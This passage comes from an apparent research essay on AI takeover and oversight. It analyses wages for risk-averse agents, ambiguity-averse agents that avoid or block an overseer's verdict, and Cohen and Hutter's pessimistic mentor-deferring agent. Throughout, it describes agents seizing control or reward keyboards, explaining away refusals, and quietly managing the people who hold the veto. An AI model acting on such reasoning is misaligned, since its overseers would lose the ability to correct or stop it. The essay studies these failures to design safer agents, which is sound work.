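The increase is tiny because half of all takeover attempts in the example fail, and an agent that fails faces the same unpredictable world with no pay. If the agent cooperates, it goes unpaid only 49 per cent of the time, and in the other 51 per cent the payment removes nearly all of the harm. The more the agent fears human rule, the more it wants to avoid being unpaid under it.

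The same reasoning applies to instructions that the agent thinks are dangerous. The agent earns money by obeying, and if it can spend that money even after a catastrophe has begun, it cares mainly about the chance of a catastrophe in which it can't. It may therefore obey an instruction that raises the total risk of catastrophe, even though it is risk-averse. Suppose it is 50 per cent sure that it could be paid and spend the money after a catastrophe had begun. Obeying can then double the total risk without raising the risk of a catastrophe in which it can't spend the money, so the agent obeys. If it is 90 per cent sure, it tolerates a tenfold increase. It would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure to obey an instruction that multiplies the risk by 1,000.

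Forethought doesn't regard the last case as solved. When the risk of catastrophe is already very low, even a sensible instruction may multiply that risk many times, and the agent may then disobey.

### Fear of error and dislike of risk

A robust-control agent has no particular dislike of gambles but fears that its probabilities are wrong. In the simplest case, it makes exactly the same choices as Forethought's agent, which trusts its probabilities but dislikes gambles.

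If the agent's utility is its wealth w in dollars, the multiplier rule assigns an option the value −λ log E[exp(−w/λ)], where E is the average under the reference model. Forethought's agent, with risk aversion α, has expected utility 1 − E[exp(−αw)]. When α = 1/λ, both values rise as E[exp(−αw)] falls, so the two agents rank all options in the same order. For example, a risk aversion of 0.01 per dollar corresponds to a λ of $100. Onatski and Stock note a similar equivalence in control theory between one kind of robust control and control by a risk-averse agent.

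The two agents would explain their choices differently. The robust-control agent values a 50 per cent chance of the universe at only $69.31, because it imagines an adversary that changes the model so that the takeover always fails. The $69.31 is the penalty the adversary pays the agent for this change. The adversary can also cut the chance that people keep their promise of $394 from 51 to 2 per cent, but the expected payment and the penalty then add up to $69.33. The agent cooperates because the promise is worth 2 cents more than the takeover.

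More fear doesn't make the agent better behaved in every way. Forethought warns that an agent that is too averse to risk may steal a small sum it is almost sure to get. The multiplier rule gives these values:

| Option | λ = $100 | λ = $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Steal $10 with a 99% chance of success | 9.89 | 9.83 |
| Try for the universe with a 50% chance | 69.31 | 6.93 |
| Cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 | 69.33 | 7.13 |

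At λ = 10 the agent still prefers cooperation to a takeover, but it prefers theft to both. Fear discourages large gambles but not small, safe offences, such as acting without asking when nobody is likely to notice.

### What the agent already has to lose

An agent that shares its overseer's aims may not need wages, because it already benefits whenever she lets a good action through. In the running example, with p = 0.9, ε = 0.12 and λ = 100, the agent values acting at 7.81 and deferring at 7.70, so it would gain a little by removing the overseer. But if it tries and fails, people shut it down and it gets nothing from future decisions.

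The next table shows how likely success must be before the agent tries to take control. The last column adds an arbitrarily large danger under human rule that only a successful takeover removes. These calculations are new and assume that the outcomes of the decisions and the danger are independent of one another.

| Decisions still to come | Success needed if human rule is harmless | Success needed if human rule is extremely dangerous |
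|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 99.1% | 53.7% |
| 100 | 99.995% | 99.955% |

An agent with a hundred decisions ahead has so much to lose that even an enormous danger barely changes its choice, but an agent with a single decision left will attempt a takeover even if it fails more than nine times in ten. The benefits of cooperation have to be large compared with λ, as the $394 was compared with $100.

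In the hundred-decision case, fear of error makes the agent less willing to take control. If human rule were harmless, an agent with no such fear would need a 97.5 per cent chance of success before it tried. If danger from human rule lowered its expected payoff by 10,000, it would try at any chance above about 7 per cent. An agent that fears error, with λ = 10, and faces no such danger wouldn't want control even if it were certain to succeed, because it values deferring at 6.5 per decision and acting at 5.1.

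### Where the match breaks down

Fear of error matches dislike of risk only when the agent has a single reference model. Suppose the agent has two models of the people who promise to pay it. They keep their word 90 per cent of the time in one and 12 per cent in the other, and the agent thinks the two models equally likely. The average is 51 per cent, so Forethought's agent accepts the $394. An agent that takes the lowest multiplier value across its models, with λ = 100, values the offer at 12.5, because it plans for the model in which people usually cheat. It prefers the takeover, which it values at 69.3. A larger payment wouldn't help, because in the 12 per cent model even an unlimited sum would be worth less than 13.

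An agent that averages its multiplier values across the two models, as Lanzani's does, would value the same offer at about 113 and readily accept it. So even with the same average chance of payment, whether people can buy an agent's cooperation may depend on how it combines its models. To persuade the most suspicious kind of agent, people would have to be more likely to pay than the takeover is to succeed under every model it takes seriously.

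The match also requires the agent to doubt all its probabilities, including the chance that a takeover succeeds. If the agent were certain that this chance was 50 per cent, and doubted only its other probabilities, it would value an attempt to gain the universe at half the value of the universe. Fear of error therefore doesn't restrain an agent that knows the odds, although risk aversion still does.

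Risk aversion may also last longer than fear of error. Forethought argues that an agent with constant absolute risk aversion would keep it after reflecting on it, because the agent consistently maximises expected utility. Repeating gambles doesn't undermine it either, because if the agent dislikes each of several independent gambles, it dislikes the whole set. Fear of error can fade as evidence builds up, as it does in Lanzani's model, and an agent that came to trust its model would no longer find $394 enough.

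The multiplier rule makes an agent cautious about whatever it values, which may not be money. If an agent cares only about a goal that costs at least a million dollars to pursue, $394 is worthless to it. Forethought wants agents to be risk-averse about resources whatever else they value, and the fear that their model is wrong wouldn't produce that by itself.

### When the agent is nearly sure to win

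A very powerful agent might be almost certain that a takeover would succeed. If it sees a 99.9 per cent chance of success and a 99 per cent chance of being paid for cooperating, no sum would give it a reason to cooperate when the prize from a takeover is large enough. Forethought's example agent, if it were certain of being paid $800, would cooperate until its chance of a successful takeover passed about 99.97 per cent.

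Forethought accepts that payment might not sway this kind of agent. It hopes payment will work on earlier, weaker systems, which may include the same system earlier in its training. Such a system has to consider that an apparent opportunity to take control may be a test, that monitors may be watching, or that its training run may fail. People could pay it to reveal that its goals differ from theirs, or to do research that makes later systems safer.

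A sceptic could reply that this only delays the attempt until it is more likely to work. An agent willing to gamble might try too early and fail, which would warn people more clearly than a deal struck quietly in a laboratory. But relying on that warning means risking that the early attempt succeeds. The value of the delay depends on whether people use the time to make later systems trustworthy.

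### When nobody can promise to pay

The agent has to believe it will be paid. Forethought expects this to be manageable because the sums are small and developers could build a record of keeping their promises. Developers could also pay far more than the minimum in case they misjudge how risk-averse an agent is. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training agents to be risk-averse also increased their preference for sooner rewards, which may make them care less about wages promised for later.

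The reply fails if cooperation brings the agent nothing. If a failed takeover would also leave it no worse off, then even a small chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. Fear of an unpredictable world gives the agent more reason to try, since a takeover is then its only chance of escaping that world. In Forethought's argument, caution leads to cooperation only when cooperation reliably gives the agent something it wants.

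The payment must also reach the agent in the worlds it fears most. In the example with red and blue paperclips, the agent is as likely to be paid in a catastrophe as otherwise. If the overall chance of payment were still 51 per cent but fell to 10 per cent in a catastrophe, perhaps because the disaster had destroyed the company that made the promise, the chance of a catastrophe without payment would be 18 per cent if the agent cooperated and 10 per cent if it tried to take control. The agent would therefore try to take control, however large the payment.

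### When the agent cares about human welfare

Forethought thinks a cautious agent could be especially dangerous if it cares only about human welfare. Suppose people tell it to do something that would almost certainly make life much better but would slightly raise the chance of a hellish future. The agent might refuse even if people judged the risk well worth taking. It might even try to drive humanity extinct, because that would rule out a hellish future for people.

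Payment may not help much, because the money has to buy enough welfare to matter on the agent's scale. If the earlier example used welfare in place of paperclips, and a dollar bought a thousandth of a unit instead of a whole unit, the $394 would remove only 0.4 per cent of the harm of a catastrophe, and the agent would prefer to try to take control. A payment of $394,000 would have the original effect. But if the agent measures welfare across the whole future of humanity, a dollar may buy so little of what it cares about that no affordable payment would be enough.

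The agent may also find a gentler way to reduce the risk. *The Veto Variable* points out that concern for human welfare rules out destroying humanity, but not managing the few people who hold the veto. The agent could leave them their formal powers and make sure they never want to use them.

Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare without limits. It prefers agents that follow instructions within fixed constraints. For such an agent, a catastrophe would mean seriously disobeying or breaking a constraint, so its fear of catastrophe would be a reason to obey. Whether this works depends largely on what the agent counts as disobedience, since it might quietly steer its overseer's decisions without ever disobeying an instruction.

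## Would an ambiguity-averse agent want to hear the human's answer?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their off-switch theorem to a standard result that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, which says that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Good's theorem fails for agents that plan for the worst model, so an agent that doubts its model in this way won't necessarily want to hear the overseer's opinion, and may even pay to avoid hearing it.

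### Good's theorem

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain Good's theorem with two urns, one full of black marbles and the other of white. A coin toss decides which urn a marble will come from. A gambler can bet on black, winning 3 if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white, so the bet is worth 1 on average. A gambler who can first find out which urn it is will bet only if it is the black one, which raises the average to 1.5. The news may be bad, since a gambler who learns that it is the white urn expects to win nothing, but the theorem is about the average over all possible answers, before the gambler hears one.

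The proof takes one line. Let f(j, k) be the probability of hearing answer k times the expected payoff of option j after that answer. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the value of choosing the best option after hearing each answer, and the right side is the value of choosing a single option beforehand. After any answer, the agent can still pick the option it would have chosen beforehand, so hearing the answer can't make the total smaller. If some answer would change the agent's choice, the total is larger.

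The evidence has to be free, meaning that getting it changes neither the agent's options nor the value of any outcome. In Bradley and Steele's example, a friend offers to reveal the killer to someone who is thinking of reading *Murder on the Orient Express*. The offer costs no money, but accepting it would spoil the book. The agent also has to maximise expected utility with a single set of probabilities, and be certain that it will revise them by Bayes' rule when the answer comes.

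### An answer that makes things less clear

This example is new but has the same structure as another of Bradley and Steele's urn problems. An action is worth +10 if it is good and −6 if it is bad, and the agent knows that the odds are even. Acting therefore has an expected value of 2, and shutting down is worth 0. The agent can first ask the overseer whether the action is good. Her answer is right with the same probability r whether the action is good or bad, but the agent knows only that r is somewhere from 0 to 1.

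For now, her answer is only advice, which the agent may ignore. If she approves, the chance that the action is good is r, so acting is worth 16r − 6. If she refuses, that chance is 1 − r, so acting is worth 10 − 16r. The worst case is −6 either way, at r = 0 after an approval and r = 1 after a refusal. A maxmin agent therefore shuts itself down whatever she says, and gets 0. If it can foresee this, it prefers to act at once for 2, and it would give up any amount up to 2 to avoid hearing her.

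Before hearing the answer, the agent put the chance of a good action at exactly 50 per cent. After either answer, that chance could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Statisticians call this dilation. Seidenfeld and Wasserman described in 1993 which sets of probabilities are prone to it, and in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994) they note that dilation conflicts with Good's result. Bradley and Steele credit *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2008) with similar cases in which people effectively pay to avoid free evidence.

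Bradley and Steele explain the conflict by imagining a committee. In the overseer example, one member is sure that the overseer is always right and another is sure that she is always wrong. Each would want to hear her answer if they could act on it alone, because the first would do what she says, the second would do the opposite, and each would expect to gain 5. But they know that the committee always defers to whichever member is more pessimistic about an action, so it will do nothing whatever she says. Both therefore vote against asking her.

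An agent that averages over r and arrives at 0.5 loses nothing by asking, because it learns nothing from her answer and acting is still worth 2 afterwards. But it may still have a reason not to ask. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that an agent that maximises expected utility can be rationally required to refuse free evidence if it isn't sure how it will update. If the averaging agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would overreact to a refusal and shut itself down, asking lowers its expected payoff by 0.1, because she refuses half the time and each overreaction loses it 2. In his paper on the off-switch game, Neth adds that exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable, so real agents will at best approximate it, and a capable one will probably know this about itself.

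Some agents that fear their model is wrong are not subject to dilation. A robust-control agent with a single reference model and a fixed λ chooses just like a risk-averse agent that maximises expected utility, so Good's theorem applies to it too. The theorem no longer protects an agent that has several reference models and values each option by the lowest multiplier value among them. If the overseer is always right in one model and always wrong in another, and λ = 100, this agent values acting at about 1.7 before she answers and −6 after either answer.

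### Advice and binding verdicts

An agent that defers has to accept the overseer's answer as well as hear it. If her verdict is binding, the agent gains 10 when she approves a good action and loses 6 when she approves a bad one. Deferring is worth 0.5 × 10r − 0.5 × 6(1 − r) = 8r − 3, which is more than the 2 from acting only if r is above 0.625. A maxmin agent defers only if the lowest value of r that it takes seriously is above 0.625.

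| Possible values of r | After approval | After refusal | Worth of advice | Worth of a binding verdict | Worth of acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Shut down | Shut down | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Act | Act | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 to 1 | Act | Shut down | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 to 1 | Act | Shut down | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2 |

When r is between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent doesn't mind listening, because nothing the overseer says will change what it does. When r is at least 0.8, the agent asks her and does what she says, whether or not her verdict is binding.

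A maxmin agent that puts r between 0.5 and 1 would rather not hear the overseer's answer, even though she is never worse than a coin toss and may be perfect. An agent that knew r exactly would lose nothing by asking her, whatever the value in this range, and an averaging agent that put r at 0.75 would defer and get 3. The maxmin agent would obey a refusal if it heard one, because she might always be right. But when deciding whether to ask, it considers only the case in which she is guessing, and in that case obeying her would leave it worse off than not asking.

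This suggests that the overseer shouldn't wait for such an agent to ask. If she gives her verdict unprompted, a refusal will stop it. If the agent thinks r could be anything from 0 to 1, an unprompted approval will stop it too, which is presumably not what she wants. But the agent can foresee this, so it has a reason to give up as much as 1 to avoid receiving her message. Designers who rely on unprompted verdicts would have to make sure that the agent can't block her messages.

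Neth points out that an agent's reason for not deferring depends on whether the human's verdict is binding. If the system carries out the verdict automatically, the agent may refuse to defer because the verdict might be wrong. If the agent makes the final choice, it may refuse because it doesn't want the information.

### Committing to a plan in advance

The problem arises because the agent expects to change its mind. Before the overseer answers, its best course is to act regardless of what she says, which is worth 2, but after she answers, it does best to shut down. One remedy is to have the agent choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it.

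If r could be anything from 0 to 1, the agent has four simple plans. Acting whatever the human says is worth 2, and never acting is worth 0. Doing what she says and doing the opposite are each worth −3 in the worst case. The agent therefore commits to acting whatever she says, after which it no longer has any reason to avoid her answer, but has no use for it either.

An agent that puts r between 0.5 and 1 and has not committed to a plan avoids asking the overseer, but it would obey a refusal that reached it. If it commits to a plan, it lets her speak and goes ahead regardless, so she loses the only power she had. Commitment leads to deference only if r is above 0.625 in every model, and in that case the agent would have obeyed without committing.

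In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) show that commitment can also make an agent's choices depend on money it has already spent. Their example uses a version of Ellsberg's urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow. The agent can first pay 3 to guarantee that a yellow ball wins it 10. If it then learns that the ball isn't yellow, it can bet on red or black to win 10. An agent that prefers known odds pays and plans to bet on red, since it then wins on red or yellow. If the price were above 3.33, it wouldn't pay, and it would plan to bet on black. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, it faces the same choice between red and black whether or not it paid, but a committed agent still chooses based on whether it paid. An agent committed in this way might obey an overseer's refusal on one occasion and ignore an identical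 refusal on another, depending on what it had already spent.

An agent might also fail to foresee that it will change its mind. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call such an agent naive and show that it can end up with an option that is worse in every possible outcome than another it could have had. But naivety can help the overseer. If r is between 0.5 and 1 and the designers attach a tiny reward to asking, the naive agent asks because it intends to act anyway, then hears a refusal and obeys. This correction works because the agent doesn't understand itself, which is a poor thing to rely on as a system becomes more capable.

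### Changing how the agent learns

Other remedies let the agent choose freely after hearing the answer but change how it updates its beliefs. An agent with a set of models usually updates each one separately by Bayes' rule. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed that the agent instead drop whichever models would make it abandon its original plan.

In the overseer example, the original plan is to act regardless of what she says. To keep to it, the agent has to drop every model in which r is below 0.375 after an approval, and every model in which r is above 0.625 after a refusal. So it stops believing that she might be very reliable as soon as she says no. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to the proposal in general because it makes the agent's beliefs depend on its plans as well as on the evidence. This is a serious fault for oversight, since the agent would explain away her refusals and could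 do so every time.

Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that an agent with a set of models is sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant, and that ignoring it avoids dilation. An agent that ignored the overseer's answer would still put the chance of a good action at 50 per cent and would get 2 by acting. Nothing the overseer said would change what the agent did, as with a committed agent.

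Both remedies at least let the agent ask, so it could record how often the overseer is right. If she were right 160 times out of 200, a standard 95 per cent interval would put r between about 0.74 and 0.85. If the agent kept only the values in that interval, deferring would be worth at least 2.9, and it would start to defer. But the usual rule drops a model only if the evidence was impossible under it. A record containing both right and wrong answers therefore rules out only r = 0 and r = 1, however long it is. To benefit from the record, the agent needs a rule that also drops models that fit badly. Someone has to decide how badly a model may fit before the agent drops it, and that decision affects how soon the overseer's verdict starts to influence the agent.

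### Is the rule itself at fault?

Some economists see all this as evidence against the maxmin rule. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, hold that most economists would call it absurd or irrational for an agent to avoid free information. In their 2008 draft, they compare such an agent to a statistician who chooses not to look at all the data. They accept that a smoker can sensibly throw away cigarettes to guard against a later craving, because a craving can't be reasoned away. But an agent builds its own model of the world, and they think a rational agent that found itself avoiding evidence would change its model.

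Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that turning down free information reflects a trade-off that arises naturally under ambiguity. In the overseer example, an agent that can't commit to a plan can protect the 2 it expects from acting only by turning down the information. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with the critics about existing theories and thinks a rational agent should look for robust choices rather than avoid ambiguity as such. Unlike the critics, Nehring thinks such an agent may legitimately break the usual consistency conditions.

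Accepting the critics' view would mean building agents that average over their models. This removes the aversion to information but doesn't make the agents defer. The averaging agent with r at 0.5 is willing to ask the overseer, but then acts as it would have without asking. Neth also sees a drawback in ruling out other kinds of agent, since many people are sensitive to ambiguity and might want AI systems to share that attitude. But a designer who builds such a system can't guarantee that it will want to learn what those people prefer.

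Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who criticize ambiguity aversion, think people learn to avoid unknown odds because, in real life, someone else may be able to manipulate them. They call this response sensible when there is an opponent and a mistake when there is none, as with an urn in a laboratory. An AI agent receiving messages from its overseer could be in either situation. If an intruder might have taken over the overseer's account, the agent has good reason to include a model in which every verdict is wrong. If the agent is certain that the messages come from her and that she is trying to help, it has much less reason to include that model. Securing the channel may do more to make the agent defer than changing its decision rule.

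Bradley and Steele prefer to weaken the rule. They don't think any plausible rule for an agent with a set of models can completely forbid avoiding free evidence, but they want one that never requires the agent to avoid it. The maxmin rule sometimes does. According to Bradley and Steele, so does any rule that ranks all the options but violates an axiom called independence strongly enough to reverse a preference. (Independence requires an agent that prefers A to B to prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.) Under their alternative, the agent rejects an option only if another option is better under every model. They prove that this rule always allows the agent to learn free evidence.

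When verdicts are binding, their rule allows the agent to defer if r is at least 0.625 in at least one of its models, whereas the maxmin rule requires this in all of them. If r could be anything from 0 to 1, the agent may defer or act without asking, and the rule doesn't favour either. Designers could instruct the agent to defer whenever the rule allows it, but it would then defer to an overseer it knows nothing about. If she were always wrong, it would lose 3 on average instead of gaining 2.

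## Can a worst-case agent be built that provably defers?

An agent that plans for the worst model may conclude that asking a human isn't worth it. Its designers can prevent this by not leaving that decision to the agent. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst but gives up control whenever a fixed test requires it. The paper proves that this agent will probably never be the first to cause any of a very wide range of events, including catastrophes that its designers can't define.

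### How the pessimistic agent works

The agent acts in a long series of steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each one. It starts with a list of world-models, which can include every computer program that might generate what it sees. It gives each model a probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it collects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β (beta). It then chooses a plan by applying the maxmin rule to this set.

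Suppose four models have probabilities of 60, 30, 7 and 3 per cent. With β at 0.95 the agent keeps the first three, and with β at 0.98 it keeps all four. A higher β therefore makes the agent more pessimistic.

Because a pessimist explores little, the agent also has a mentor, who may be a human or a program already known to be safe. When the agent asks, the mentor chooses the action, and the agent can't refuse it. The overseer in the running example judges proposals instead.

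The agent asks the mentor for help in two situations. The first is when the mentor might do much better. To check this, the agent randomly picks a world-model and a model of the mentor, with likelier ones picked more often, and estimates the value of following the mentor if both were true. It asks when this estimate exceeds its worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the estimate is 0.7, the worst-case value is 0.4 and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent asks 15 per cent of the time. The second situation is when its worst-case value is exactly zero, in which case it always asks.

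Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking falls towards zero.

### Why it leaves new things to the mentor

The safety theorem is about events that have never happened, such as the deletion of a hospital's only copy of its records. An event can be anything that a program could detect from the agent's history and next action, within certain limits on time and memory. Nobody needs to write the program.

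The proof uses an altered copy of the true model of the world, in which reward is zero forever once the event happens. Until then, both models make the same predictions, so if the altered model starts with c times the probability of the true one, evidence can't change that ratio.

The true model can lose probability through bad luck, but it probably won't lose much. The chance that its probability ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value, w, is at most 1 in 100. Cohen and Hutter compare one divided by the true model's probability to a price that never rises on average. If such a price had more than a 1 in 100 chance of rising a hundredfold, people could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling if it rose that much.

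The models that the agent leaves out have a combined probability of less than 1 − β. If the altered model's probability stays above that, the agent can't leave it out. Any plan that starts by causing the event is then worth zero in the worst case. If another plan is worth more than zero, the agent prefers that one, and if none is, it asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes the event on its own, over its whole life, is therefore at least

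1 − (1 − β)/(c w)

If c times w is 0.001, a 99 per cent guarantee needs a β of about 0.99999, so the agent can ignore only one part in 100,000 of its belief. If β is 0.99, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

The proof can fail only if the true model loses too much probability. A β that gives 99 per cent safety for one event therefore gives it simultaneously for all events with the same or a larger c. Events that are easier to describe tend to have a larger c. Under a common prior that halves a model's probability for each extra bit in its program, c is about one in a thousand for an event that takes 10 bits to describe and about one in a million for one that takes 20.

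Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise w but not c, since evidence can't distinguish the altered model from the true one. For the 20-bit event, 99 per cent safety would need a β of about 0.99999999 even if the agent were nearly certain of the truth.

Suppose routine work earns 0.6 per step and a new method earns 0.9, but an agent assigns probability 0.001 to an altered model in which the new method ruins everything. A sufficiently pessimistic agent continues with routine work, while an agent that averages over its models adopts the new method.

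### Why taking control is useless to it

If nobody has ever removed the mentor's power to decide, doing so is an unprecedented event. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with the same probability as in the main theorem, such an event can't be useful to the agent, because any plan's worst-case value is zero at the moment the plan causes the event. This holds no matter how much reward the most likely model predicts after a takeover, or how certain the takeover is to succeed.

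Cohen and Hutter also discuss an agent whose operators type in its reward at a keyboard. Under one model, the reward is whatever number someone types. The best plan is then to seize the keyboard, and keeping it might require controlling all existing infrastructure. Under a second model, the reward measures how satisfied the operators are. An agent that averages over the two models could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set judges the plan by the second model and sees little value in it. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal, and say that readers should take the worry that an agent would seize the keyboard more seriously than the reassurance that a pessimistic one would not.

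The protection also depends on the agent's history. If people once switched off oversight for maintenance and the rewards kept coming, the agent has evidence that switching it off doesn't always bring ruin. A narrower event, such as oversight going off when nobody ordered it, may still be unprecedented. But a narrower event takes longer to describe, so its c is smaller and β has to be higher.

### When failing to take control is the disaster

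The same argument seems to work in reverse. A model could match the truth until a certain step, after which reward is zero forever unless the agent has taken control by then. Before that step, no evidence can count against this model either, so a high β keeps it in the set, alongside the model in which taking control is ruinous.

The following calculations are new. The reward is 0.5 per step, each step's reward counts 10 per cent less than the one before, and the deadline is the tenth step. Values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1.

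| Step | Plan | If taking control is ruinous | If failing to take control is ruinous | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take control now | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | Work until step 10, then take control | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 1 | Never take control | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 10 | Take control | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | Don't take control | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

For nine steps the agent carries on working, because taking control early is the worst plan. On the tenth step every option is worth zero, so it asks the mentor. Taking control and letting the deadline pass would both be unprecedented, and since the agent can't avoid both, it leaves the choice to the mentor. The theorem therefore holds in the mirror case too.

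This result depends on the design. Zero is the lowest possible reward, so no model can make failing to take control worse than taking it. The agent asks only because Cohen and Hutter designed it to ask when its worst-case value is zero. Under the maxmin rule alone, the two options on the tenth step would tie, and the agent might take control.

A precedent can also change the result. Suppose oversight was removed once before without harm, and no narrower model that predicts ruin remains in the agent's set. Taking control on the tenth step is then worth 0.5 and holding back is worth zero, so the agent takes control. Similarly, an agent that had run for a year without oversight would treat oversight as unprecedented and wouldn't introduce it unless the mentor did.

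Raising β has a drawback as a remedy, because it also lets in models whose deadline is the current step. If these make every action look ruinous, the agent has to ask each time. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's worst-case value is zero only a finite number of times, but their theorem doesn't bound that number.

### What the guarantee costs

The bound depends on w, the starting probability of the true model. If the true model isn't on the agent's list, w is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem therefore covers ambiguity, even over an enormous set of models, but not strict misspecification. Cohen and Hutter reply that assuming the list contains the true model is mild if the list includes all computable models. But they also say that the agent is practical to compute only when its models are very simple, and a short list of simple models is much less likely to contain the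 true one.

The agent's planning never compares asking with acting, since it values each plan as if it would carry out every step itself. The theorem therefore doesn't show that fear of error makes an agent want to ask. The model also has no off switch, so the mentor has no say unless the agent asks. As the agent asks less often, people have less and less influence over routine decisions. Deference also fades in an averaging agent that has learned enough, but the pessimistic agent keeps leaving unprecedented events to the mentor throughout its life.

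The guarantee also allows the mentor to cause the event, so it protects against the event only if the mentor avoids causing it. Cohen and Hutter argue that the mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger, because people may be unlikely to cause a complicated disaster by accident, even if they couldn't spot the steps leading to it. The overseer in the running example has a harder task, because they have to tell good proposals from bad ones.

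But the agent may make the situation worse before it defers, and a human mentor could then be handed control one step away from a much worse outcome. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. The agent learns to favour heads. A mentor acting alone would probably never make an onlooker 99 per cent sure that the choices are biased, but with the agent involved this is certain to happen. If β is close enough to 1, the theorem implies that the mentor probably makes the choice that finally convinces the onlooker, after the agent's choices have nearly done so.

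### Can an averaging agent do the same?

Developers of language models use a simpler safeguard. They train a model to earn reward, but penalise it for moving too far, measured by relative entropy, from a base model that predicts what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why this may fail if the base model averages over theories of human behaviour. In a new situation, the base model gives a small probability to people doing something simple but extreme, because that possibility can't be ruled out. A reward-seeking agent can then adopt that behaviour for a modest penalty. If the base model's probability is one in a million, the penalty is only about 20 bits over the agent's whole life.

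More data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The researchers would replace the averaging base model with an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what the human would do.

Averaging can still produce deference if the agent has enough to lose. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent thinks a huge loss is unlikely as long as things stay familiar. A new event makes the loss more plausible again. If the agent puts a probability of q on losing L at every step from then on, its future is worth at most

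(1 − q) − qL = 1 − (L + 1)q

A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1, which must happen by the time q reaches 2/(L + 1). If q is one in a thousand, an L of 1,999 is enough. An agent that averages over models can normally disregard one this unlikely, but here the loss is large enough to offset the low probability.

This agent has a stronger guarantee than the 2020 agent. If L is large enough for a given event, the agent has no chance of causing the event before a mentor does. Each extra bit in the event's description roughly doubles the L required. Ebtekar and Cohen also bound how quickly the agent learns. The number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows at most roughly as the two-thirds power of time, or about 10,000 in the first million steps, ignoring constants.

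Precedent matters here too, because the guarantee weakens as an event is repeated. In the mirror case, the mentor again decides if both taking control and holding back carry enough risk of the large loss.

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is also impossible to compute exactly, and it can't tell good novelty from bad. It may never achieve a result better than any mentor could, because such a result would be unprecedented. It might also build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor who took over from the original might be unable to stop. Like the 2020 agent, it plans as if it would never have to give up control. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this with an agent that believes its off switch does nothing and so has no reason to guard it. Such an agent may still find that people treat it differently after pressing the switch, and try to prevent that. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their design to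 be more robust because the agent's own low estimate triggers the handover, after which a mentor can shut it down.

### Asking when a mistake can't be undone

Other researchers have studied how often an agent must ask for help to avoid irreversible mistakes. For example, an agent might face two buttons, one that gives high reward forever and one that gives low reward forever. It can't tell which is which without pressing one, so however well it plans, it can't guarantee a good result without prior knowledge or someone to ask.

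Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, assumes an advisor who never walks into a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent picks one of its hypotheses at random and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a period of time. It takes each action only if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis the agent still takes seriously. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act. The agent uses worst-case reasoning only for this safety check, and the rest of its planning is ordinary.

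Kosoy proves that the agent comes close to the best possible result over long horizons, even if the advisor rarely chooses the best action. The bound on how often the agent delegates grows with the fourth root of the planning horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times longer raises it only about tenfold. The proof covers only cases with a finite number of hypotheses, situations and actions.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no prior over world-models. It first proves that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would.

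The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own safe action, so that asking in one region reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 regions and a million steps, and a wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the regions and must guess in the rest. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

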